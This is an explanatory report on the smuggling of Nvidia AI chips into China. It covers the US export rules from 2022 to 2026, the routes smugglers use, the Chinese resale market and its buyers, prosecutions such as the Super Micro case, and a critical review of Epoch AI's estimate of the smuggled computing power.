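# AI chip smuggling into China: its scale, the prosecutions, and what stronger enforcement could achieve

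## What counts as smuggling an AI chip into China?

AI chip smuggling into China means physically bringing advanced processors into the country in violation of US export law. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of its most capable AI chips to China in order to limit the computing power Chinese companies can use for advanced AI models. Smugglers have still brought in large numbers. But some of the restricted chips now in China arrived legally, and Chinese companies also use restricted chips in other countries. Whether a transaction is legal depends on the chip, the route and where the buyer is headquartered. It also depends on the date, because the US government has rewritten the rules almost every year.

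### Chips, servers and H100-equivalents

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Most of the chips at issue are graphics processing units (GPUs) that the American company Nvidia designs for data centres and that TSMC, a contract manufacturer, makes in Taiwan. The oldest relevant model is the A100, followed by the H100 and H200, and then by the B200 and B300 from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Buyers usually want whole servers, which are computers that usually hold eight of these chips, and most smuggled chips travel inside servers.

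A new chip does several times the work of an old one, so researchers measure the computing power ("compute") a buyer has gained in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would do the same arithmetic. The research organisation Epoch AI converts chips to this unit by comparing how many 8-bit operations each performs per second. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate of the smuggled total, converts 400 A100s from one case to 126 H100e, so an A100 counts for a little under a third of an H100. A B200 counts for more than two. The unit doesn't account for memory, so an H200 counts the same as an H100 even though it holds more data and reads it faster.

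### A licence requirement that stays with the chip

The legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the regulations under it. As BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) explains, the Act covers exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which change the user or the use of the goods inside a single foreign country. The sale of a server between two companies in Kuala Lumpur can therefore need the US government's permission, even years after the server left its American supplier.

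The requirement also applies to chips that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims jurisdiction over certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology or software. For advanced chips, that claim applies worldwide.

Sellers can apply to BIS for a licence, so a licence requirement is not quite a ban. BIS decides under a published policy. If that policy is a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses unless the applicant can overcome the presumption, whereas "case-by-case review" has no presumption either way. Hong Kong counts as part of China for licensing purposes, and the chip rules treat Macau the same way.

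Some restrictions depend on who the buyer is. The Entity List names organisations that no one may send controlled goods to without a licence. BIS added the Chinese technology company Huawei in 2019. A listed company can try to buy through a subsidiary that is not on the list. In September 2025, BIS issued a rule extending the restrictions to affiliates of listed companies. It suspended the rule that November and has since prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027.

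Anyone who unlawfully exports, reexports or transfers the goods, whatever their nationality, can face criminal charges or a civil penalty. Brokers, freight forwarders and buyers can also be liable if they handle goods knowing that someone has exported them unlawfully. "Knowledge" in these regulations includes awareness of a high probability, so deliberately avoiding questions does not protect a seller.

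### The chip rules from October 2022 to December 2026

Earlier American measures had targeted chipmaking equipment or particular companies. The rule that BIS released on 7 October 2022 applied to chips themselves, if they exceeded set limits on both how fast they calculated and how fast they exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia kept selling to China by offering chips with slower data exchange, named the A800 and H800.

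BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023) closed this route by dropping the test of data exchange, and widened the set of countries for which exporters needed licences. BIS also put two Chinese developers of AI chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, on the Entity List. Contract chip factories then needed a licence to supply those companies, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The most far-reaching change took effect on 17 November 2023 and required a licence to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company took delivery elsewhere.

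Nvidia responded with another weakened chip, the H20, which became popular in China. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for the H20 as well. It let sales resume in July 2025, but the Chinese government then restricted imports of the chip.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, in return for a 25% payment to the US government. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January by moving exports of the H200 and comparable chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Blackwell chips are too powerful to qualify. The rule caps total shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what the maker ships to customers in the United States. The Chinese recipient must screen its own customers so that barred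 parties cannot use the chips remotely. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the goods before they leave. On 24 February 2026 David Peters, the Commerce Department official in charge of export enforcement, told a House committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, and moved the headquarters requirement into it. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the new system, which left it unclear whether the older requirement still applied. If it did not, Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia could buy top-end chips there without a licence (Quartz, 2026). BIS settled the matter on 31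 May 2026. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) states that the requirement of November 2023 had applied all along, so the notice restates an existing rule rather than creating a new one. It adds that genuine data-centre operators who otherwise comply with the regulations need not switch off chips they already have, "until further notice".

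The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and made two large changes. First, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is a qualifying company with an American headquarters or parent. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had found a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent to these countries would end up elsewhere, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Before the rule took effect, a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could usually buy restricted servers without a licence, and the first unlawful act came when someone sent them on.

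The other change, on rented computing power, requires a licence for chips that the exporter, reexporter or transferor knows will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, or 95 servers. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by spreading the work over several sites. The control also covers an operator who installs chips for a permitted purpose and later turns them over to Chinese customers.

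The same rule formally abolished most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Parts of the regime are still unsettled in December 2026. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027, and data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get a licence to continue.

### Smuggled, stockpiled, licensed and rented chips

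People arguing about Chinese access to American chips often fail to distinguish smuggled chips from other kinds of supply. A smuggled chip is one that someone physically brought into China without the licence that US law required at the time. The H20s that Nvidia delivered before April 2025, like the A800s and H800s of 2022 and 2023, are reduced-performance models that entered lawfully, and a later ban did not make them contraband. Chips sold under licence, such as any H200s that BIS approves under the January 2026 policy, are lawful as long as the parties keep to the conditions.

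When a Chinese company rents chips, it pays a data centre abroad and uses the servers over the internet, so the chips never enter China. BIS concluded in an advisory opinion of January 2009 that supplying computing capacity in this way fell outside the export regulations, and it repeated that view in 2014. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), American export controls therefore did not stop data centres from serving customers who could not legally have been sent the chips. The November rule restricts this practice but does not ban it entirely. The rule also contains assertions about the legality of past arrangements that Morrison Foerster considers open to challenge, so the common understanding that such rentals were lawful until November 2026 may not be final.

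Suppose a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent bought 200 servers of H200s in early 2026 and rented all of them to an AI developer in Beijing. No chip crosses the Chinese border, and the arrangement was commonly understood to be legal when it began. With 1,600 chips, or roughly 25 million units of processing performance, it is now about twice the size at which the new control applies, and the operator needs a licence by February to keep renting to the developer. With 50 servers it would fall below the threshold. If the operator continues without a licence, it risks action by BIS, but it is not smuggling under the definition used here. Epoch AI's count also excludes rented compute and covers only chips and servers that have physically moved into China.

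If the company then ships the same servers to Shenzhen, that is a reexport, and without a licence it is smuggling. Washington now allows H200 sales to China, but the lenient policy covers only shipments from the United States. Applications to send the same chips to China from a third country still face a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). A Chinese data centre can therefore hold two identical H200s, one legal and one smuggled, that differ only in their paperwork and the route they took.

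If the company had assured its supplier that the servers would stay in Malaysia while it planned to send them on, it would also have committed diversion, which means sending goods to a buyer, use or country other than the one declared. An intermediary that buys in its own name for a hidden customer is called a pass-through company. Diversion and smuggling usually occur together, but one can occur without the other. Servers that disappear from a Malaysian data centre may be in China, a third country or a warehouse, and until someone traces them, the evidence supports only a finding of diversion.

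The case is harder when a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary buys servers and keeps them in Malaysia. Anyone who sold to such a subsidiary without a licence after November 2023 broke US law, even if they believed the requirement had lapsed with the AI Diffusion Rule. But no chip has gone to China, and the subsidiary's engineers may use the servers just as a company lawfully renting them would. The sale is an export violation but not smuggling, so it does not belong in an estimate of smuggled chips.

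Reselling a smuggled server inside China is not illegal under Chinese law, Epoch AI notes, but it is a further violation of US law, which requires a licence for transfers within China as well as for shipments to it. A trader in Shenzhen who never leaves the country has little to fear from US law and can look for customers fairly openly. Journalists and researchers have been able to interview such traders and count their listings, and much of what is known about the smuggling trade comes from this resale market.

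## How do restricted chips reach China, and who buys them?

Most server smuggling begins with an ordinary sale. A company with no visible link to China places the order, a manufacturer ships the goods to a permitted address, and someone then sends them on to the mainland, often through Southeast Asia and Hong Kong. No public case covers the whole journey, so a full account has to combine several. Court papers have the most detail on the order and the first shipments, trade records on border crossings, and journalists' interviews on the sale inside China.

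### From the factory to a Chinese buyer

Nvidia sells mainly through distributors, server manufacturers and authorised resellers, whose account managers are supposed to check who the buyer is. There are few of these firms. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* (Harithas, 2024), a study for the Washington think tank CSIS, counted only 18 in Japan.

Smugglers therefore need a buyer that looks legitimate. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes two methods as the most likely for large-scale smuggling. In one, shell companies buy fairly small quantities from resellers in several countries and send them on to China. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company outside China, buy large quantities directly from server or chip makers, and send some of the chips to China.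 The cloud company is harder to catch because it has a data centre and a plausible reason to order thousands of chips.

Smugglers can also get chips by lying to the seller about the end user. In October 2024 a company called Hao Global bought 60 H100 baseboards from Lenovo for $10.8 million, according to The Wire China. A baseboard is the circuit board that connects up to eight GPUs in a server, so the order covered as many as 480 chips. Domestic sales need no export licence. A man named Hsu told Lenovo's compliance team that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen.

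Sellers sometimes detect smuggling attempts. In a case brought in March 2026, US authorities allege that three men faked end-user certificates and invented buyers in Thailand to supply China. One of them allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) recounts from the court records that a company's compliance checks stopped that purchase and that a second attempt, for 500 servers, also failed. But a smuggler who is refused can try other sellers. Harithas points to small resellers, which may hold surplus stock and often can't afford the screening software, databases and training that large distributors have. The owners of a shell company that attracts suspicion can also close it and open another.

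After the sale, the manufacturer assembles and delivers the server, and then has little reason to follow up. Very large orders are an exception. Epoch AI cites a $120 million order that a broker calling himself William arranged for a Chinese electrical appliance company. Its size triggered a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI nevertheless counts the order's 2,400 chips among those smugglers diverted. An inspector can confirm that servers are in a room on a given day, but not that they will stay there. The Super Micro case also involves allegations of dummy servers.

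The chips next pass through a third country. In November 2024 an international logistics company collected Hao Global's boards from a Lenovo distribution centre in North Carolina, took them to New York, and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong. Other shipments go through Vietnam. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an investigative group that works from trade data, found that a Vietnamese company with apparent links to a Chinese electronics firm had sent one batch of 8 A100s and another of 16 to a company in Hong Kong. Vietnam's supply of A100s had come from Nvidia's Singapore branch through Taiwan.

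Customs officers in these countries could notice such shipments, but export control is not their main job. Harithas observes that governments built customs agencies to collect tariffs and protect domestic industry, so officers pay more attention to imports than to exports. Ports also earn money by moving goods quickly. Before November 2026, officers in Malaysia or Singapore usually had no offence to detect until a server left the country again.

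When restricted chips are exported, the paperwork may be false. Chinese sellers have told reporters that they relabel shipments as tea or toys, according to CNAS. Customs officers decide what to inspect largely from the product code on the declaration, so a false code makes a restricted server look like routine cargo. X-rays can expose a crude disguise. In June 2023, Hong Kong customs scanned 15 containers declared as wood pulp and found integrated circuits under a layer of pulp. An AI server declared as an ordinary server is much harder to spot, because the officer already expects the scan to show circuit boards.

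The freight company sees the addresses and the declaration but normally doesn't open the box. Harithas expects smugglers to prefer small private couriers, which have lighter checks and staff who may be easier to bribe. Hao Global's boards, however, travelled from North Carolina to Hong Kong with a single international courier. If the papers are in order, a large carrier is just as useful to a smuggler and attracts less suspicion.

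### Tactics in combination

Harithas sorts 11 smuggling tactics into four stages (procurement, evading customs, leaving port and transshipment) and rates how likely each tactic is to escape detection. Only human couriers get a low rating. In March 2023, for example, officers at the crossing from Macau stopped a man with an odd gait and found 239 processors strapped to his body. The ratings are Harithas's own judgements. Several of the examples are hypothetical or come from the cocaine trade, and none of the real cases in the study involves AI chips. Harithas also stresses how small chips are, calculating that 609 H100s would fit in one small freight box. Whole servers are bulkier and better suited to front companies, false declarations and transshipment.

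The study's main argument is that when smugglers combine tactics, the risk of evasion rises "almost exponentially" with the length and complexity of the sequence. By simple probability, though, longer sequences should fail more often, because every extra border is another chance to be caught. If four independent checks each stopped one shipment in five, only 41% of shipments would pass all four. Harithas concedes that a single badly forged document can ruin an operation.

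The argument is stronger if one tactic weakens the next check. Suppose a shell company in Malaysia takes delivery of 50 servers and sells them to a second local firm, which exports them to Hong Kong as used computer parts. The American supplier has a record of a completed delivery to Malaysia. The customs officer has a declaration from a local exporter that never dealt with the supplier. Neither sees any sign of a crime, and nobody can compare their records. This supports Harithas's conclusion that detection gets harder after the goods leave the first port.

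### Three pathways in public records

C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers for restricted Nvidia chips. Its report, *Covert Compute* (2026), describes three ways the chips probably reach Chinese users.

The first is purchasing by universities and research institutes. C4ADS read procurement contracts dated from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026 and found at least 56 restricted chips, worth 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million). Buyers often included them in large orders for many products, which makes the chips easy to overlook. The sellers were often regional firms not authorised to sell Nvidia products. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, bought four A100s from a subsidiary of the state-linked group Tsinghua Unigroup.

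Some of the other examples in C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* are weaker. Shanghai Maritime University wanted two A800s and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely, but the document was a tender for a contract it had not yet awarded. Peking University's health science centre bought networking equipment rather than AI chips. An A800 that a university buys today may also be legal stock from before the ban. Contracts list the buyer, the seller and the price, but rarely how or when the chip entered the country.

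The second pathway is transshipment. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted GPUs that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of about $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one H100 server. This is direct evidence of the route, but only for small consignments declared openly enough for a researcher to recognise the chips, which excludes a server declared as toys, for example.

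The evidence for the third pathway, hidden corporate ownership, comes from a single company. Megaspeed, in Singapore, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, and C4ADS reports that the company's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. This is reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that any particular chip reached China.

C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the true volume, because it counted only chips named in the documents. The gap must be very large, since 56 chips would fill seven servers, while single deals in the resale market have involved thousands.

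### The resale market and its prices

In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 active distributors of restricted chips on Chinese online marketplaces and spoke to 25 of them. Many had dozens of chips to sell each month. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips, and its reporter spoke to 11 vendors. One said that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of about 2,000. CNAS then searched three marketplaces and found 132 listings. Sellers of servers claimed to have an average of around 1,200 GPUs in stock, and sellers of loose cards around 400. CNAS warns that these figures are "likely unreliable", and several brokers may be advertising the same goods.

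Epoch AI's researchers assume, based on judgement rather than measurement, that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, with a plausible range of 57% to 96%, and that end users arrange the rest themselves. *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation by the hardware-review outlet GamersNexus, also found middlemen in China who match buyers with suppliers, and repair shops that salvage parts from dead boards.

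Epoch AI's tables give enough detail to calculate the mark-up on two deals. A trader named Leslie Zhou handled about 2,000 chips that sold for $103 million, a mark-up of 106% on the roughly $50 million they would have cost from the manufacturer. A broker called Mike handled 4,800 chips worth $180 million that resold for $230 million, a mark-up of 28%.

The resale prices per chip were much closer, at about $51,500 for Zhou's and $47,900 for Mike's. William's order was for 2,400 chips at $120 million, or $50,000 each. Chinese buyers therefore seem to have paid a going rate of about $50,000, and the two mark-ups differ mainly because the original price was about $25,000 a chip in one deal and $37,500 in the other. Each mark-up includes whatever the smugglers spent on freight, commissions and bribes, so their profit was smaller. Neither deal comes close to Harithas's hypothetical example of an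 H100 selling for three times its retail price.

Prices for newer hardware have since risen far above that level. Chinese traders told the Financial Times in June 2026 that the price of a server with eight B300s had more than doubled in six months from 4 million yuan, or about $560,000 (TechNews, *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍*, 2026). Old A100 servers had tripled in price to as much as $82,000 (James, *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, 2026). By late November, sellers were asking up to $3.4 million for a B300 server, five to six times the American price (Ferreira, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, 2026).

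It is unclear how many buyers pay that much. Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, relayed a report that thousands of B300s had come up for sale after the new American rule on rented computing power. A week later, 方 (2026), in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*, cited the South China Morning Post for a price of $3 million but added that Shenzhen resellers had run out of B300 servers and that buyers were settling for H200s, H100s or even A100s. The $3 million asking price is weak evidence of what customers pay if dealers have no servers to sell. Rents are probably a better guide to scarcity. B300 rents inside China rose by nearly 10% from mid-November, while American rents fell by about 7% from October.

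### Who the buyers are

Public institutions are the best-documented buyers, largely because they publish their contracts. In 2024 C4ADS and the New York Times reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated bodies buying restricted Nvidia chips. Some of these bodies were on the Entity List.

The clearest recent case is Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does research on military aircraft and missiles and has been on the Entity List since 2001. In October 2026 it bought two H200s for 874,700 yuan ($123,000) from a little-known local supplier, according to *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista 2026, Reuters). BIS can now license H200s for other Chinese customers, but it normally refuses licences for this university. The stated user was the management school, which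 would be an unusual place for weapons research.

The university's cybersecurity school also signed two seven-month rental contracts in January, each for a server with eight H200s at about 441,000 yuan. Renting eight chips for seven months cost about as much as buying one chip. Baptista's review of 26 Chinese procurement and corporate records from 2026 found similar purchases and rentals elsewhere. Shenzhen University bought three H100s, and Beihang University, which has close ties to the aerospace and defence industries, bought four A800s. The records gave little information about where the chips came from or where the rented servers were.

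Private AI companies and data centres probably buy far more, but they don't publish tenders. The evidence for these purchases comes from brokers who described orders for hundreds or thousands of chips, start-ups that told reporters the chips were easy to get, and a rental market for B300s in China, since someone there must own the servers. Some of the chips may not stay in China. One Shenzhen vendor told the South China Morning Post that he also sells to Russians and Iranians.

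### Private trade or state programme?

The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, presents smuggling as part of a Chinese state strategy that also includes espionage and the infiltration of companies. It notes that more than $50 million in wire transfers from China funded one smuggling network. But these transfers show only that someone in China paid for the chips, and a private AI company would have paid the same way.

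The resale market looks much more like ordinary commerce than a central buying programme. Dozens of sellers compete and advertise, and some sell to foreigners. Such a programme would also fit poorly with government policy, since Beijing has restricted imports of the H20 and its regulators have warned that Nvidia chips may be a security risk. Parts of the defence sector still want the chips, according to The Wire China.

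The Chinese state buys restricted chips and tolerates the trade in them. Its universities and institutes spend public money on the chips and publish the contracts. Chinese law requires public purchasers to verify that a supplier can deliver before they sign, so officials almost certainly know about the trade. The government could ban resale but has not.

This judgement is firmer for the small sellers than for the largest operations. The alleged Super Micro scheme and the chips apparently missing from Megaspeed account for about 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of diversion cases. Little is publicly known about who ended up with that hardware, although there are allegations of military customers in the Super Micro case. If a state body ordered a large part of it, most smuggling by volume could be state-directed even though most smugglers are private traders.

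## How many chips have been smuggled, and what share of China's computing power are they?

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips directly. Epoch AI's estimate, the most detailed, is that the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips (660,000 H100e) had been smuggled by the end of 2025, or about a third of the computing power in China. Its researchers think there is a 90% chance that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because the estimate depends on the share of smuggling that ever comes to light, for which the researchers used an informed guess.

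### Estimates from 2023 to 2026

In late 2023, researchers at CNAS thought smuggling was still limited to hundreds or low thousands of chips, but they expected it to grow. By June 2025, CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers had brought about 140,000 chips into China during 2024. The researchers multiplied the number of sellers in the Chinese resale market by the number of chips each one sold in a year. Because they knew neither number well, they used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and calculates the total. The 90% interval ran from about 17,000 to more than 770,000 chips.

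ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, extended the count through 2025. Aqib Zakaria kept the CNAS figure for 2024 and simulated a further 312,000 H100e for 2025, for a total of 452,000. The Super Micro case, which US prosecutors brought in March 2026, raised his median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. The article probably dates from April 2026, not April 2025 as Epoch AI lists it, because it covers all of 2025 and treats the Super Micro case as recent news.

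Epoch AI published its own estimate on 29 April 2026, with a comparison that converts all the figures to the same units.

| Estimate | Period | Chips (median) | H100e (median) | 90% interval, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 176,000 to 565,000 |
| The two combined | 2024–25 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
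| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimates differ more on computing power than on the number of chips. Epoch AI estimates 23% more chips than the other two combined but 47% more computing power, because it assumes that smugglers carried newer models. It assumes that about 83% of the chips smuggled in 2024 were H100s or H200s, compared with 67% in CNAS's estimate, and that about half of those smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. Epoch AI also estimates that the number of chips rose by two-thirds in 2025 while their computing power tripled, mostly because the models were newer.

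The three estimates roughly agree, but they are not independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed much of the CNAS method for half of its model. All three also rely on the same few newspaper investigations of the resale market.

### From alleged diversions to a total

The first half of Epoch AI's model starts from 12 alleged diversions in 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed. The cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents.

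The largest entry is the Super Micro case, in which prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion worth of servers were diverted. The researchers convert this to about 80,000 chips and assume that half were B200s. At about 2.5 H100e per B200, the entry comes to 141,000 H100e. The next entry, Megaspeed, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but when Nvidia inventoried the company's sites, it found hardware equivalent to only about 86,000. The researchers count the missing 50,000, mostly Blackwells, as 111,000 H100e. The other ten cases add about 30,000 H100e.

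Very few of these chips are documented as having reached China. One entry, for 1,776 H100s, is based on a plea deal. In the original Super Micro indictment, prosecutors explicitly traced only $510 million worth of servers to China, though they also alleged that most of the pass-through company's orders ended up there.

The model therefore discounts the list. It uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion for the value diverted in the Super Micro case, and zero to 50,000 for the number of Megaspeed chips that reached China. It then applies a general discount for false or exaggerated reports, assuming a median accuracy of 80%.

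The resulting estimate covers only smuggling that has come to light. To estimate total smuggling, the model divides this figure by the detection rate, the share of smuggled chips that authorities or journalists ever learn about, even long after delivery. The median detection rate is about 25%, which implies about three chips in unknown cases for every chip in a known one.

A simplified version of the calculation uses single numbers. The midpoint of the Super Micro range is three-quarters of the full entry, or about 106,000 H100e. Half of the Megaspeed entry is about 55,000. Adding the 30,000 from the smaller cases brings the total to 191,000. Multiplying by 80% for accuracy leaves 153,000, and dividing that by 25% gives about 610,000.

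| Assumed detection rate | Total smuggled, H100e |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

The top and bottom rows are close to the ends of the 90% interval that Epoch AI reports for this half of its model, 180,000 to 1.6 million. Uncertainty about the detection rate alone is enough to produce nearly all of that range.

Dividing the raw 282,000 by 25% gives 1.13 million, more than twice the full simulation's median of 530,000. Most of the difference comes from the discounts. The general discount lowers the result to about 900,000, and the allowances for Super Micro and Megaspeed lower it further to 610,000. The remaining gap is probably due to the shape of the distributions. When some inputs are lopsided, the median of the simulated totals generally differs from the total calculated using each input's median.

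### From sellers to a total

The second half of the model estimates sales inside China without using the diversion cases. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Both distributions have a long upper tail, so their medians are below the midpoints of these ranges, at about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips each. Multiplying the medians gives 118,000 chips. Adjusting for the roughly 18% of chips assumed to bypass such sellers raises the estimate to 144,000 for the year, close to the CNAS figure. For 2025 the researchers widened the range to between 20 and 200 sellers because fewer reporters had published counts.

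They also allowed for much larger sellers during part of 2025, because a Financial Times investigation that July found that more than $1 billion worth of AI chips had been smuggled into China between April and July, after the United States blocked sales of the H20. One seller, Gate of the Era, had handled almost $400 million worth. The B200 was the most sought-after and most widely available chip.

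Epoch AI converts the $1 billion to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e. A full year at that pace would bring in about 176,000 H100e, little more than a third of the 480,000 estimated for 2025. The larger figure can be right only if the newspaper saw just part of the trade or smuggling was much heavier in the other months. The newspaper plausibly missed some of the trade, since it reported a minimum. Whether smuggling was heavier in the other months is harder to judge, because demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when the US government let H20 sales resume in July, and it is unclear whether demand recovered after China restricted H20 imports.

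### Combining the two halves

The resale half gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The researchers combine the two halves, giving more weight to the diversion half because it has specific quantities from court cases, but the combined median of 660,000 is closer to the resale median.

This happens because the simulation draws a value from each half and averages them, and both halves have a long tail of very high values. If each half could produce only 200, 500 or 1,400, with equal chances, the median of each would be 500, but the median of the nine possible averages would be 800.

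Averaging the two estimates also narrows the interval, because they are seldom both very low in the same draw. The combined lower bound of 290,000 is therefore higher than the lower bound of either estimate. That would be reasonable if their errors were unrelated, but five of the 12 diversion cases also appear in the resale evidence, and reporters' access to the market affects both estimates. Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000, which looks too confident because the diversion estimate alone leaves a one-in-twenty chance of a total below 180,000.

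### The detection rate and double counting

The researchers based the 25% detection rate on the rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (about 33%). They considered these better comparisons than drug smuggling because chip smuggling also involves false accounts and invoices. They also argued that detecting smuggling is easier than stopping the chips before they reach the buyer, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can go back through years of earlier deals.

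The argument supports a detection rate well above the interception rate, but it doesn't support 25% over 15% or 40%. In the simplified calculation, a 15% rate gives about 1 million H100e and a 40% rate gives about 380,000. Epoch AI also gives inconsistent ranges for the detection rate, with 10% to 80% in its main text and 10% to 60% in a footnote. Using 60% instead of 80% as the upper bound would change only the low end of the estimate, raising the simplified total from 190,000 to 255,000 H100e.

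Using a single detection rate for every case is another simplification, because a scheme involving billions of dollars leaves more records and witnesses than a trader with 60 chips. If investigators have found half of the volume in schemes the size of Super Micro's and Megaspeed's but only a tenth of the volume in small ones, the total would be about 500,000 H100e. That is not far below the original result, but small operations would account for almost half of the total, compared with about a sixth under a uniform rate of 25%.

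The model averages its two halves instead of adding them, so a chip that appears in both is not counted twice in the total. Some of the chips the Financial Times reported are probably also in the indictment, because the newspaper named Super Micro servers among the popular products in the resale market.

Double counting within either half would inflate the result. On the resale side, a chip that passes through two brokers may appear in the sales of both. On the diversion side, the main doubt is whether the two largest entries, Megaspeed and the unnamed pass-through company in the Super Micro indictment, overlap. Epoch AI treated them as separate because reporters had identified other suppliers for Megaspeed. However, prosecutors link the two cases in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), a press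 release of 8 December. They allege that the defendants diverted servers to China "on Behalf of Megaspeed and its Customers", among others.

Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), from a newsroom that uses AI tools, describes an alleged plan to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese firm, with Megaspeed as the hidden buyer rather than the pass-through company. That would be about 8,000 chips, or 20,000 H100e if all were B200s. Servers ordered in another firm's name may never have appeared among Megaspeed's own imports, in which case they are not part of the missing 50,000 chips.

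Even a complete overlap would not overturn the estimate. Removing the Megaspeed entry would lower the simplified total from 610,000 to about 435,000, and the blended figure would fall by less because its resale half would not change. The new allegations could also raise the estimate. The model gives Megaspeed only partial weight because there was little evidence that its missing chips had gone to China. If a court accepts that Megaspeed was buying for Chinese customers, a higher weight would be reasonable, and full weight would raise the simplified total to about 790,000.

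The evidence fits a total of several hundred thousand H100e better than a much lower or higher one. Most of the Super Micro and Megaspeed allegations would have to be wrong for the total to be in the low tens of thousands. If it were above 1.5 million, about nine-tenths of the trade would have to have gone undetected, including other operations as large as the two largest known ones.

### Nvidia's denials and the admission of December 2026

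Nvidia has better records than any outside researcher, but for years it denied that there was a problem. According to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used to say he was certain that nobody was smuggling or diverting the company's chips to China. When House members questioned him for nearly 12 hours on 1 December 2026, most of his answers were "I do not recall" or "I don't know".

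Huang admitted during the session that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). According to *Willful blindness* (Curi, 2026), the House Republican who chaired the questioning said Huang had "recanted" his earlier position on smuggling.

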